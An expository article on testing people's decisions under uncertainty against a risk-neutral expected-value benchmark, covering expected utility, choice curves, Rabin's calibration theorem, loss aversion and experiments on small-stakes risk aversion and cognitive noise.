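# Testing People's Choices Under Uncertainty Against a Risk-Neutral Expected-Value Benchmark

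## Expected value, risk neutrality and the invest-or-not task

A risk-neutral person cares only about the average payoff, so the risk-neutral benchmark is the choice that would earn the most money on average. Experimental economists and psychologists offer people gambles or risky investments, pay them real money depending on their choices and on chance, and compare those choices with the benchmark. People often depart from it, and researchers disagree about what the departures mean.

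In the simplest experiments of this kind, participants make a yes-or-no choice. For example, a person has a 50% chance of winning $10 and can pay $2 to raise that chance to a higher figure, which the experimenter states in advance. The $2 is not refunded, whether or not the person wins. Paying looks like a bad choice if the chance rises to 55% and a good one if it rises to 95%, so there must be a point in between where it becomes worthwhile.

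The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Declining leaves a 50% chance of $10, so its expected value is 0.5 × $10, or $5. Paying $2 to raise that chance to p has an expected value of p × $10 − $2. The two are equal when p is 70%, so a risk-neutral person pays if p is above 70% and declines if it is below.

The rule holds for any prize and any cost. Write V for the prize, c for the cost, p₀ for the chance of winning without the investment and p₁ for the chance with it. Investing has the higher expected value when

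p₁V − c > p₀V, that is, when (p₁ − p₀)V > c.

Investing raises expected value only if the gain in probability times the prize exceeds the cost. The probability of winning after investing must therefore be above the decision threshold, p₀ + c/V, which here is 50% + 2/10 = 70%. A cost of $4 would raise the threshold to 90%. At any cost above $5, the threshold would exceed 100%, so no improvement could justify investing.

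Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) applied the same rule to a fantasy-sports game in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*. They pointed to other decisions with the same structure, such as whether to choose a treatment that may save a life, hire someone who may help a firm meet a contract deadline, or take a course of study that may bring a promotion. They call a choice that follows the rule "utility-optimal", meaning optimal for a risk-neutral person.

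### Expected utility and the risk premium

Only the ratio of cost to prize enters the rule. A risk-neutral person would therefore treat paying $200,000 for a better chance at $1 million the same as paying $2 for the same improvement in the chance at $10. Many people would not. Expected utility allows for this difference because it is the probability-weighted average of how much each outcome is worth to the person, which need not be proportional to money. A risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value, and a risk-seeking person prefers the gamble. In expected utility theory, the utility function is a straight line for a risk-neutral person, concave for a risk-averse person, with each further dollar adding less than the one before, and convex for a risk-seeking person.

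Suppose the person starts with $2 and values a final sum of money at its square root, a concave function. The table compares the two options at the risk-neutral threshold of 70%.

| Option | Final sum | Expected value | Expected utility | Equally good sure sum | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | $12 or $2, 50% each | $7.00 | 2.44 | $5.95 | $1.05 |
| Pay | $10 (70%) or $0 (30%) | $7.00 | 2.21 | $4.90 | $2.10 |

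The risk premium is the difference between a gamble's expected value and the sure sum a person finds equally good. Both options here are gambles, so both carry a premium. Paying carries the larger premium because it brings a 30% chance of ending with nothing. The person declines when the chance of success is 70% and pays only when it reaches about 77%.

Risk aversion can lower the threshold as well as raise it. If the same person starts with $10 and investing costs $4, the risk-neutral threshold rises to 90%. At that probability, investing is safer than declining, with a risk premium of about 22 cents against 43 cents. The square-root function puts the threshold at 88%, so this risk-averse person invests slightly too readily by the benchmark. With $10 and the original cost of $2, the threshold is 69.9%, almost equal to the benchmark. How far anyone should depart from risk neutrality when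 a few dollars are at stake is a separate dispute.

The square root belongs to a family of functions that researchers fit to real choices. *Risk preferences impose a hidden distortion on measures of choice impulsivity*, for example, models an option's value as p × v^α, where v is the dollar amount and α is estimated for each person. An α of 1 means risk neutrality, a higher α means risk seeking, and a lower α, such as the square root's 0.5, means risk aversion.

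### Why researchers want a known right answer

Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, argues that psychologists who study decisions need a benchmark. The field aims to improve judgements and decisions, and nobody can tell whether a decision has improved without a criterion for a good one. Normative models supply that criterion, while descriptive models explain how people actually decide. Baron insists on keeping the two apart, because a researcher who assumed that people are rational and derived the standard from their behaviour would probably conclude that nobody needs help.

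The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats expected utility theory as an account of how people should decide, and notes that classical economics often uses it as an account of how they do. The encyclopedia's companion entry (2022) on rival theories calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that it covers all rational preferences.

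The risk-neutral benchmark is narrower than expected utility. Kale and colleagues describe comparing choices with it as common practice in research on judgement and decision-making, citing Jonathan Baron's textbook *Thinking and Deciding*. The book's chapter on the normative theory of choice under uncertainty begins with expected value, then covers expected utility, and includes a separate section on the utility of money. In the 2012 article, Baron says that the main normative standard for decisions is to maximise expected utility, and that the right answer to a decision question usually depends on the values of the person deciding. An experimenter who adopts the risk-neutral benchmark sets those values for the participant by treating every dollar as equally valuable. This gives the task a known right answer, but it also means that a participant with other values can give a different answer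 without making an error.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) also say that before calling a choice biased, a researcher should ask whether a rational agent who perfectly understood the information provided could have worked out the best response from it. In the $10 task, the participant needs to know the prize, the cost, both probabilities and the rule for payment. Someone who never learns that the chance of winning without paying is 50% cannot work out the 70% threshold. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions and found that only 10 had given participants enough information in at least one condition.

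They also separate the quality of a decision from its result. Taking an umbrella when rain is forecast is not a mistake just because the day stays dry. Likewise, someone who pays $2 for a 90% chance of winning and then loses has still chosen well by the benchmark.

### The choice curve

Real participants rarely switch cleanly from declining to paying. The same person may pay for a 75% chance on one trial and refuse it on another. Researchers therefore model the probability of investing, usually with a logistic curve:

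P(invest) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − m)))

Here x is the strength of the evidence for investing, such as the chance of winning after paying. The indifference point, m, is the strength of evidence at which the person invests half the time; psychologists also call it the point of subjective equality, or PSE. The slope, b, measures how sensitive the person is to the evidence, and a steeper curve means that their choices change more sharply around the indifference point. Many studies report sensitivity as a just-noticeable difference (JND), the extra evidence needed to raise the rate of investing from 50% to 75%. The JND equals about 1.1 divided by b, so a smaller JND means greater sensitivity.

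Logistic models of this sort came from economics and are now an important tool in decision neuroscience. Researchers in that field use them to measure risk attitudes, choice accuracy and choice biases, according to *Logistic analysis of choice data* (2022). The scale for x varies between studies. Kale and colleagues use log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing, because earlier work on perception suggests that the brain represents probabilities in roughly that way. They set zero at the risk-neutral threshold, so a positive PSE means that a person requires too much evidence before investing, and a negative PSE means that the person requires too little.

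Two imaginary participants in the $10 task show why describing the curve requires both the indifference point and the JND. Ruth's indifference point is 80% and her JND is 2 percentage points. Paul's indifference point is 70%, exactly on the benchmark, but his JND is 10 percentage points.

| Chance of winning after paying | Benchmark | Ruth pays | Paul pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | decline | 0% of the time | 25% |
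| 65% | decline | 0% | 37% |
| 75% | pay | 6% | 63% |
| 80% | pay | 50% | 75% |

If the experimenter shows these four offers equally often, Ruth agrees with the benchmark on 64% of trials and Paul on 69%. Their departures cost them nearly the same in expected value, about 24 cents a choice for Ruth and 22 for Paul, so they would score similarly on accuracy or earnings. But almost all of Ruth's departures are refusals of good investments, while Paul refuses good investments and accepts bad ones equally often. Baron defines a bias as a systematic deviation from the normative model, as distinct from random error, so only Ruth has a bias in his sense. Advice to be bolder might help her but would do little for Paul, who needs to judge the odds more accurately or use them more carefully.

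### What a shifted threshold might mean

Ruth's 80% still needs an explanation, and the curve is compatible with several.

She may dislike risk. If she starts with $2 and her utility for money follows the power function with α = 0.4, then 80% is her correct threshold and she has made no mistake. Loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size, could also produce this threshold. Someone who gave the loss of the $2 as much weight as a loss of $7, and was otherwise risk-neutral, would have a threshold of 80% too.

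She may misjudge the probabilities. A risk-neutral person will be indifferent at a stated 80% if she takes it for 70%, or if she believes that the chance without paying is 60%. *Lesson 2*, a tutorial in the documentation for bauer, a software package that models such choices, shows that the same fitted number can be described as a preference or as a misjudgement. In its example, a person chooses between a sure payment and a gamble that wins 55% of the time. A risk-neutral person wants the gamble's prize to be at least 1.82 times the sure payment. Someone who holds out for twice the sure payment can be described as risk-averse, or as choosing the way a risk-neutral person would if they thought the gamble won only 50% of the time.

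A participant may also understand the odds and have no objection to risk, but miscalculate. One who subtracts the $2 from the prize and then subtracts it again as a cost will arrive at a threshold of 75%. Other mistakes lower the threshold. Anyone who forgets that the prize could be won without paying will compare $10 × p with $2 and invest at anything above 20%. Hullman and colleagues classify such failures by stage, from the person's starting beliefs, through reading the information and revising those beliefs, to choosing the best action. Misunderstanding the task can contribute at every stage, so they regard any test for a particular bias as also a test of whether participants understood the instructions.

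Noise is a less obvious candidate, since it did not move Paul's indifference point. But many experiments estimate risk attitude by counting safe choices, and random errors can distort a count. In *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues discuss a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, on which a risk-neutral person picks the safer one twice. Someone with the same preference who chooses at random on a fraction e of the rows will make 2 + 3e safe choices on average, and so will look risk-averse, because errors lead to the safer lottery on eight rows and to the riskier one on only two. A second list put the switching point lower down, where noise makes a moderately risk-averse person look less risk-averse. In a large Danish sample, people with higher scores on a reasoning test made fewer safe choices on the first list and more on the second.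 A link between reasoning ability and random error could produce both results, but a stable link between reasoning ability and taste for risk could not. The invest-or-not task has the same weakness if most of its offers lie on one side of the threshold.

Finally, the payment scheme may reward something other than expected value in the task. Suppose the experimenter gives Ruth $2 to start with and promises an extra $5 if she finishes with any money. Paying and losing would now cost her the bonus as well, so a risk-neutral person's threshold for paying would rise from 70% to 80%. A researcher who still scored Ruth against the 70% threshold would record a bias even if she followed her incentives perfectly. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers evaluate decisions by the same rule they use to pay for them.

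## Theoretical arguments for and against risk neutrality at small stakes

One explanation for Ruth's 80% threshold in the $10 task was that she dislikes risk. In expected utility theory, dislike of risk comes from the curvature of the utility function, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a range of a few dollars. A person with some savings and a smooth utility function should therefore be close to risk-neutral in most laboratory tasks.

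The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that an expected-utility maximiser with a differentiable utility function will always want a sufficiently small stake in any bet with positive expected value (restated in Rabin, 2000, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*). In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson (1963) recalls making a similar point to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who had defined a coward as someone who refuses to bet at two-to-one odds even when he can choose his side. Samuelson replied that the bet had to be sufficiently small, because otherwise a change in the marginal utility of money (the value of one more dollar) could affect the choice.

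### How small the risk premium should be

Suppose a person with wealth w faces a gamble ε whose average payoff is zero and whose variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is σ². Her risk premium, π, is then given by

E[u(w + ε)] = u(w − π)

For a small gamble, the left side is approximately u(w) + ½σ²u″(w), because the average of ε is zero and the average of ε² is σ². The right side is approximately u(w) − πu′(w). Setting the two equal gives

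π ≈ ½ A(w) σ², where A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w).

A(w) is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. It measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the person gets richer.

With logarithmic utility, u′ is 1/w and u″ is −1/w², so A(w) is 1/w. For someone with $50,000, A(w) is 0.00002. A coin flip for plus or minus $10 has a variance of 100, so the risk premium is ½ × 0.00002 × 100 = $0.001, or a tenth of a cent. Doubling the stake quadruples the premium, so it is about $10 for a flip of $1,000 and a thousandth of a cent for a flip of $1.

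In the $10 task, this person's threshold differs from 70% by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The square-root function in the earlier example gave a threshold of 77% only because the person's entire wealth was $2.

If Ruth has savings, her utility function would have to be extremely curved to explain her 80%. If A is the same at every level of wealth, it would need to be about 0.44, or 22,000 times the logarithmic figure. An extra dollar would then be worth about 1% as much to her once she was $10 richer. She would also refuse a coin flip between losing $2 and winning any sum, however large.

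### Rabin's calibration theorem

Those figures depend on a particular utility function. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem that covers every increasing, concave utility function of wealth. For example, suppose a person refuses, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If she maximises expected utility, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

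Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give an accessible proof of a slightly weaker version, in which the large loss is $1,680:

1. Refusing the bet at wealth w means that gaining $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would take away. On average, each of the 110 dollars above w is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as each of the 100 dollars below it.
2. Because utility is concave, no dollar is worth more than the one before it. The dollar at w + 110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at w − 100, which is $210 lower.
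3. She refuses the bet at every wealth level, so the argument applies again $210 higher up. After t steps of $210, a dollar is worth at most (10/11)ᵗ as much as it was at the start.
4. Call the value of a dollar at her present wealth one unit. The first $210 she gains adds at most 210 units, the next $210 adds at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. The total can never exceed 210 × 11 = 2,310 units, so no prize is worth more than that to her.
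5. As she gets poorer, the value of a dollar rises by at least 10% with every $210 lost. The first $210 costs her at least 210 units and the next at least 231. Eight such steps, or $1,680, cost at least 2,400 units, which is more than any prize could make up for.

Rabin gives many other examples, including bets as small as those in laboratory experiments.

| If she always refuses an even chance to | she must also refuse an even chance to |
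|---|---|
| lose $10 or gain $10.10 | lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $10 or gain $11 | lose $100 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $105 | lose $2,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any sum |

The theorem assumes that the person weights outcomes by their probabilities and values her final wealth with one concave function, whatever the size of the bet. It also assumes that she would refuse the small bet over a wide range of wealth levels, not just at one.

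The argument also works if she refuses the small bet only over a limited range of wealth. Suppose she refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, and her utility function is not convex above that point. At $340,000, she must still refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

The theorem doesn't describe how people behave, so to turn it into an objection to expected utility theory, Rabin adds the claim that many people would refuse the small bets and hardly anyone would refuse the large ones. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020) note in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that he relies on introspection for this claim.

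Rabin concludes that the diminishing marginal utility of wealth does not explain aversion to modest risks. Some researchers had found that expected utility fits laboratory choices better than expected value does. Rabin counts that as evidence against expected utility theory, because the theory implies that people in a laboratory should be virtually risk-neutral. The binary lottery procedure pays participants in chances to win one fixed prize, so that their risk aversion will not affect their choices. Rabin objects that it reliably works only for expected-utility maximisers, who should be virtually risk-neutral in a laboratory anyway.

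Anyone who thinks expected utility over total wealth is the standard of rational choice therefore has good reason to accept the risk-neutral benchmark for a $10 task. They also have good reason to treat Ruth's threshold as a mistake, unless something other than money is at stake. To defend her caution as a reasonable attitude to the money, they would have to give up part of that standard.

### Loss aversion, income and the evidence from small bets

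Rabin's preferred explanation is loss aversion, which he and Richard Thaler defended in a 2001 article. A loss-averse person's utility function has a kink at the status quo, with a steeper slope for losses than for gains. The kink remains however small the stakes, so Arrow's result does not apply. If losses count double, a coin flip for plus or minus $10 is as bad as a certain loss of $2.50, a risk premium 2,500 times the tenth of a cent calculated above. The same person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 but accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,100, so her caution over small bets does not imply absurd choices over large ones.

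This explanation also needs narrow framing, which means judging a gamble by itself instead of together with other risks. Most people's finances already vary by far more than $10 a month. If someone considered the coin flip together with that variation, it would seldom change whether she gained or lost overall, so the kink would hardly affect her decision.

Rabin and Thaler acknowledge that others can profit, at little risk to themselves, from people who are risk-averse at small stakes. Khaw and colleagues ask why the mind would produce this caution if it is against a person's interests, and they attribute it to cognitive noise.

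Cox and Sadiraj object to a different step in Rabin's argument. The axioms of expected utility theory do not specify whether prizes are levels of total wealth or amounts of income from the gamble. If utility depends on income, refusing the same small bet at every level of wealth reveals only one fact about the utility function, so Rabin cannot combine these refusals to infer extreme aversion to larger bets.

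They give an example in which the utility of a gain y is y^0.9 above $1 and linear below that. This person refuses to risk $100 for $110 however rich she is, because she would need a gain of about $149. But she will risk $1,680 for $3,412. The earlier square-root examples also fit this approach if the $2 or $10 includes only the money a participant has in the experiment. Utility of income can therefore produce a threshold well above 70% in someone with large savings.

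Models based on income have the disadvantage that choices can depend on whether the experimenter describes a sum as starting money or as winnings. Cox and Sadiraj accept that these models permit some anomalies, and they leave open whether a person with such preferences could be led through a series of trades that loses money.

They also argue that loss aversion is not a general solution. Suppose a person always prefers a certain income of x to an even chance of x − $100 or x + $110, for every x above $100. If her utility function is concave, even if it is defined on income, she must prefer a certain $6,000 to an even chance of $4,000 or a larger sum, no matter how large. She cannot lose money in any of these gambles, so loss aversion measured from zero has no effect. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, also show that arguments similar to Rabin's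 apply to general alternatives to expected utility.

In *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2013) tested whether people persistently refuse small bets. Participants in India and Germany made six choices between a certain sum and an even chance of slightly more or slightly less. The experimenters paid each participant for one choice drawn at random. In Magdeburg, a casino-based payment scheme let them offer very large sums in "contingent euros".

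| Experiment | Participants | Possible gain or loss | Certain sums | Estimated share who always refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcutta | 40 | +90 or −50 rupees | 50 to 5,000 | 82% |
| Calcutta | 30 | +30 or −20 rupees | 100 to 6,000 | 43% |
| Magdeburg | 41 | +110 or −100 contingent euros | 3,000 to 110,000 | 54% |

The estimates allow for occasional mistakes and count indifference as refusal. They are imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 62% for the second Calcutta experiment. If the people who always refused in the first Calcutta experiment were expected-utility maximisers with concave utility, they would prefer 1,000 rupees for certain to an even chance of 50 rupees or 32 billion rupees.

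This conclusion assumes that participants would also refuse at every sum between the six tested. It does not rule out every form of loss aversion. A participant who treats each certain sum as already hers will see the lower payoff as a loss, and Cox and colleagues agree that a reference point that shifts with the certain sum can avoid the problem. The experiments are therefore clearer evidence against a fixed utility function for money, whether of wealth or income, than against loss aversion.

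### Samuelson's colleague and tasks with many trials

Samuelson once offered some lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

Samuelson considered it inconsistent to refuse one bet but accept a hundred. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he might reach during the hundred tosses. After 99 tosses he would refuse the last one, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. On this view, people are wrong to think that repetition makes an unacceptable risk acceptable.

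Rabin accepts Samuelson's deduction but infers that the colleague's refusal of the single bet did not come from the diminishing marginal utility of wealth. Almost everyone would want the hundred bets, which together have an expected gain of $5,000, a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money, and a 1 in 62,000 chance of losing more than $1,000. Under Samuelson's assumptions, the colleague would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $200 or gaining $20,000.

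Loss aversion can explain both of the colleague's answers. If losses count two and a half times as much as gains, one bet has a value of ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets together gain $400 a quarter of the time, gain $100 half the time and lose $200 a quarter of the time. Their combined value is 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so he accepts them.

This matters for experiments with many trials. Suppose a participant faces the $10 task 100 times, with independent draws and an 80% chance of winning after paying. Always paying earns $600 on average, with a standard deviation of $40, while always declining earns $500, with a standard deviation of $50. A participant who considers total earnings would have little reason to decline, even if she were loss-averse, but one who judges each trial separately might decline every time.

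How often people get feedback may affect which approach they take. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking*, Thaler, Tversky and colleagues (1997) found that the investors who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money. When the experimenters raised all the payoffs enough to eliminate losses, investors accepted more risk. Announcing the result after every trial may therefore make participants more cautious than they would otherwise be.

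Pooling also depends on the payment rule. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out if the experimenter pays for every trial, but not if the experimenter pays for only one trial drawn at random, because the participant then receives the result of a single gamble, however many choices she has made.

### When caution might be reasonable

The arguments so far mostly concern why people are cautious. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that a rational person may be more cautious than expected utility theory allows. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a risk function, r, to utility and probability. For a gamble with two outcomes,

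value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only a quarter. Buchak's argument is that two people can agree on how much each outcome is worth and how likely it is, and still reasonably disagree about how far a chance of doing well makes up for a risk of doing badly.

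Applied to a coin flip, the three approaches give very different risk premiums:

| Coin flip for plus or minus | Logarithmic utility, $50,000 of wealth | Losses count double | r(p) = p², straight-line utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.001 cents | 25 cents | 50 cents |
| $10 | 0.1 cents | $2.50 | $5 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $250 | $500 |

Buchak's theory, like loss aversion, allows caution over a dollar because the risk premium can stay proportional to the stake. But the theory does not easily justify Ruth's 80% threshold in the $10 task. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, the threshold falls to 67%, because this risk function gives extra weight to improvements in a chance that is already high. If Ruth had no chance of winning without paying, the same function would raise her threshold from 20% to 45%. A risk-averse power function would need an exponent of about 7 to produce the 80% threshold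 in the original task, and Ruth would then value an even chance of winning $10 at only 8 cents.

Risk functions can also have implausible consequences of the kind that Rabin found for utility functions. In an experiment in Atlanta, Cox and colleagues asked participants whether they would give up 10 percentage points of a chance at $14 for 20 points of a chance at $4. They repeated the question at nine starting probabilities. An estimated 74% or 81% of participants, depending on how they were paid, preferred the exchange or were indifferent every time.

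An expected-utility maximiser treats this as the same exchange in all nine cases. If a person with linear utility and a risk function accepts it in every case, each 10-point step in probability must count at least two and a half times as much to her as the step below it. She would then prefer $1,000 for certain to a 50% chance of $98,000. Risk-weighted expected utility has the same mathematical form, so adding a risk function does not by itself make small-stakes caution consistent with sensible choices elsewhere.

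Repetition also weakens the case for caution under Buchak's theory. A person with the risk function r(p) = p² and linear utility would pay 50 cents to avoid one coin flip that wins or loses $1. If she considered 100 independent flips together, she would pay less than 6 cents per flip to avoid them. The theory supports substantial caution over a dollar only if she has a reason to consider that bet separately from the other risks in her life.

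The psychologist Elke Weber (1994) offered another reason for giving bad outcomes extra weight. People often have to act on an estimate of what an uncertain option is worth, and overestimating can do more harm than underestimating. A builder who overestimates the profit on a contract may go bankrupt, while one who underestimates it may only lose the contract to a competitor. A cautious estimate can be sensible in such cases, and Weber argued that unequal weights on good and bad outcomes can reflect this asymmetry.

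In the $10 task, equal errors on either side of the threshold lose the same expected value. Paying when the chance is 65% loses 50 cents, and so does declining when it is 75%. The prize and the cost already account for the monetary consequences of either mistake. Weber's argument still applies, even to a dollar, if one mistake has another drawback, such as embarrassment at having paid and lost. The benchmark would then omit something that matters to the participant.

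Error-management theory is a related argument from evolutionary psychology. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, describes a model by Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle in which a traveller sees grass moving and can either cross it or make a detour. The traveller should avoid the grass if the probability of a snake is above

(cost of detour − cost of safe crossing) / (cost of snakebite − cost of safe crossing).

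Suppose a traveller loses nothing by crossing safely, 1 unit by taking a detour and 100 units by being bitten by a snake. The critical probability of a snake is then 1%. At a probability of 2%, the traveller should take the detour because it minimises expected loss, even though there will be no snake 49 times out of 50. This choice follows the expected-value rule with unequal losses, although it looks overcautious to someone who counts false alarms.

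According to error-management theory, natural selection may have favoured a general tendency to avoid the more harmful mistake. If people also show that tendency in laboratory experiments, it could explain why they refuse good investments, but it would not justify refusing when the most they can lose is $2.

De Lara extends the model to a traveller who does not know how common snakes are and can learn only by crossing. The best strategy may be never to cross again after a bite, even if the traveller has come to overestimate the danger, because learning more means risking another bite. This reason for caution does not apply when an experimenter states the odds, but it can apply to one-dollar stakes when people have to discover the odds by investing, although learning then costs little.

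## Experiments that offer gambles with stated odds

In 1949, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee repeatedly offered the same real-money bets to ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, the experimenters showed a participant a poker hand, a prize and the odds of beating the hand with a roll of five dice. Anyone who took the bet won the prize or lost 5 cents. Prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07, and participants had $1 to bet with in each session.

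Mosteller and Nogee wanted to measure the utility of money. Expected utility theory assumes that a person who prefers one gamble to another will always choose it, but the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had found that people comparing two lights do not always pick the same one as brighter. To allow for similar fluctuations in choices about gambles, Mosteller and Nogee offered each bet many times and treated a participant as indifferent between accepting and refusing a bet when he accepted it half the time.

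The Harvard Crimson reported in 1950 that the students insisted on fair odds before they would bet, while the guardsmen would accept worse odds.

Khaw and colleagues re-examined the choices of one participant. As they describe the bet, he could pay 5 cents for an even chance of a prize, so a risk-neutral person would be indifferent at a prize of 10 cents. He became indifferent at about 10.7 cents. (Under the rules that Moscati gives, a winner did not also pay the 5 cents, and a 10-cent prize would be fair if the chance of winning were one in three.)

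At 10.7 cents, the gamble has an expected value of 5.35 cents, so his risk premium was about a third of a cent. Someone with logarithmic utility and $50,000 would have a premium of only about three millionths of a cent.

### Sure amounts against a 58% chance

Khaw and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 20 students at Columbia University. On each trial, a student chose between a sure amount and a gamble with a 58% chance of a prize and a 42% chance of nothing. The sure amount was $5.55, $7.85, $11.10, $15.70, $22.20 or $31.40, each about 1.41 times the one before. The prize took nine values between one and four times the sure amount, so the largest prize was $125.60. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble if the prize is more than about 1.72 (1/0.58) times the sure amount.

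The experimenters wanted to study intuitive judgements, so they avoided round numbers. They expected Columbia students to be able to solve simple arithmetic problems exactly, such as working out the expected value of a 50% chance of $20. They kept the chance at 58% throughout so that only the amounts of money changed.

Khaw and colleagues also repeated each problem several times in random order, to get a fresh judgement each time and measure how much a student's answers varied. Many experiments on risk instead offer each choice once and present similar choices together, which encourages participants to be consistent. Students made between 280 and 648 choices, averaging about three seconds each. The results therefore describe quick decisions, and people who took longer or used a calculator might choose differently.

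The students were cautious on average. The curve fitted to all 8,076 choices shows them indifferent when the prize was about 2.2 times the sure amount, well above the risk-neutral benchmark of 1.72. A risk-neutral person would also be indifferent there if she thought the chance of winning was 46%. When the prize was twice the sure amount, the gamble's expected value was 16% higher than the sure amount, but the curve implies that students took the gamble only about 41% of the time.

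### How imprecise judgements can produce caution

Khaw and colleagues attribute both the caution and the inconsistency to cognitive noise, random imprecision in how a person mentally represents the amounts.

Khaw and colleagues start from research on how people perceive numbers. When people judge at a glance which of two groups of dots is larger, their accuracy depends on the ratio of the two numbers, so telling 100 dots from 120 is about as hard as telling 20 from 24. When people estimate prices, their errors also grow roughly in proportion to the price. Khaw and colleagues propose that people use similarly imprecise impressions to judge a gamble, even when they can read and repeat the exact figures. They do not expect anyone to choose a sure $20 over a sure $22, because that comparison needs no estimate.

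The model has five steps. Write X for the prize, C for the sure amount and p for the chance of winning.

1. **Noisy impressions.** The person forms an impression of each amount on a logarithmic scale. Her impression of the prize, r_x, comes from a normal distribution with mean log X and variance ν². Her impression of the sure amount, r_c, comes independently from a normal distribution with mean log C and the same variance. A larger ν means more noise.
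2. **Prior expectations.** Before seeing an offer, she has a rough idea of the amounts that she is likely to face. The model assumes that log X and log C are independent and follow the same normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The amounts themselves then have what statisticians call a log-normal distribution.
3. **Decoding.** She combines each impression with her prior expectations by Bayes' rule. Her best estimate of the prize is E[X | r_x] = exp(α + βr_x), where β = σ²/(σ² + ν²) and α is a constant. The formula for the sure amount is the same, with r_c in place of r_x. Because β is less than 1, each estimate lies closer to the middle of the expected range than the impression alone would suggest.
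4. **Choice.** To maximise expected wealth, she takes the gamble if p × E[X | r_x] is greater than E[C | r_c]. Taking logarithms turns this condition into r_x − r_c > (1/β) log(1/p).
5. **Acceptance probability.** The difference r_x − r_c has a normal distribution with mean log(X/C) and variance 2ν². The probability that she takes the gamble is therefore

P(accept) = Φ([log(X/C) − (1/β) log(1/p)] / (√2 ν)),

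where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one.

She accepts the gamble half the time when X/C = (1/p)^(1/β). A risk-neutral person who judged the amounts exactly would be indifferent when X/C = 1/p. If there is any noise and σ is finite, β is below 1, so she requires a larger prize than the benchmark. She therefore looks risk-averse even though she is trying to maximise her expected wealth.

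Khaw and colleagues use σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07 for Mosteller and Nogee's participant, which gives β = 0.0676/(0.0676 + 0.0049) = 0.932. Suppose his impressions of a 10-cent prize and the 5-cent price are exactly right. After decoding, he estimates that the prize is 2^0.932, or 1.91, times the price. With a one-half chance of winning, the bet then seems worth less than its price, so he declines it even though it is fair.

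The formula puts his indifference point at 5 × 2^(1/0.932), or about 10.5 cents. This is slightly below the 10.7 cents that Khaw and colleagues report, which would need a ν of about 0.08. The fitted values imply these choices:

| Prize | Expected value of the gamble | Benchmark at a price of 5 cents | Predicted rate of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cents | 4.5 cents | decline | 6% |
| 10 cents | 5.0 cents | indifferent | 31% |
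| 11 cents | 5.5 cents | accept | 68% |
| 12 cents | 6.0 cents | accept | 91% |

He could remove the bias by acting on his raw impressions, without adjusting them towards what he expects. He would then accept a fair bet half the time, but he would earn less on average if his expectations about the offers were correct. When a prize seems unusually large compared with the price, part of the difference is probably error in his impression, and if he ignores this he will accept too many bad bets.

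The noise in Paul's choices in the $10 task made him inconsistent but left his indifference point at 70%. Here, the noise enters before the person estimates the gamble's value, and her adjustment for it moves her indifference point. If this is why Ruth declines good investments, doing the arithmetic for her might help more than telling her to be bolder.

Researchers cannot tell from the indifference point alone whether noise or preference is responsible. A person who judges amounts exactly but values v dollars at v^α is indifferent when X/C = (1/p)^(1/α), which is the same formula with α in place of β. A power function with an exponent of about 0.69 would fit the Columbia students' average indifference point. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to examine how consistent the choices are and what affects that consistency.

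### The same choices at different stakes

In the noisy-coding model, only the ratio of the prize to the sure amount affects the choice, so doubling both should leave the acceptance rate unchanged. This property, called scale invariance, keeps the risk premium at the same percentage of the stake. The model can therefore explain caution over a few cents without implying the extreme caution over large sums that Rabin's theorem derives from expected utility.

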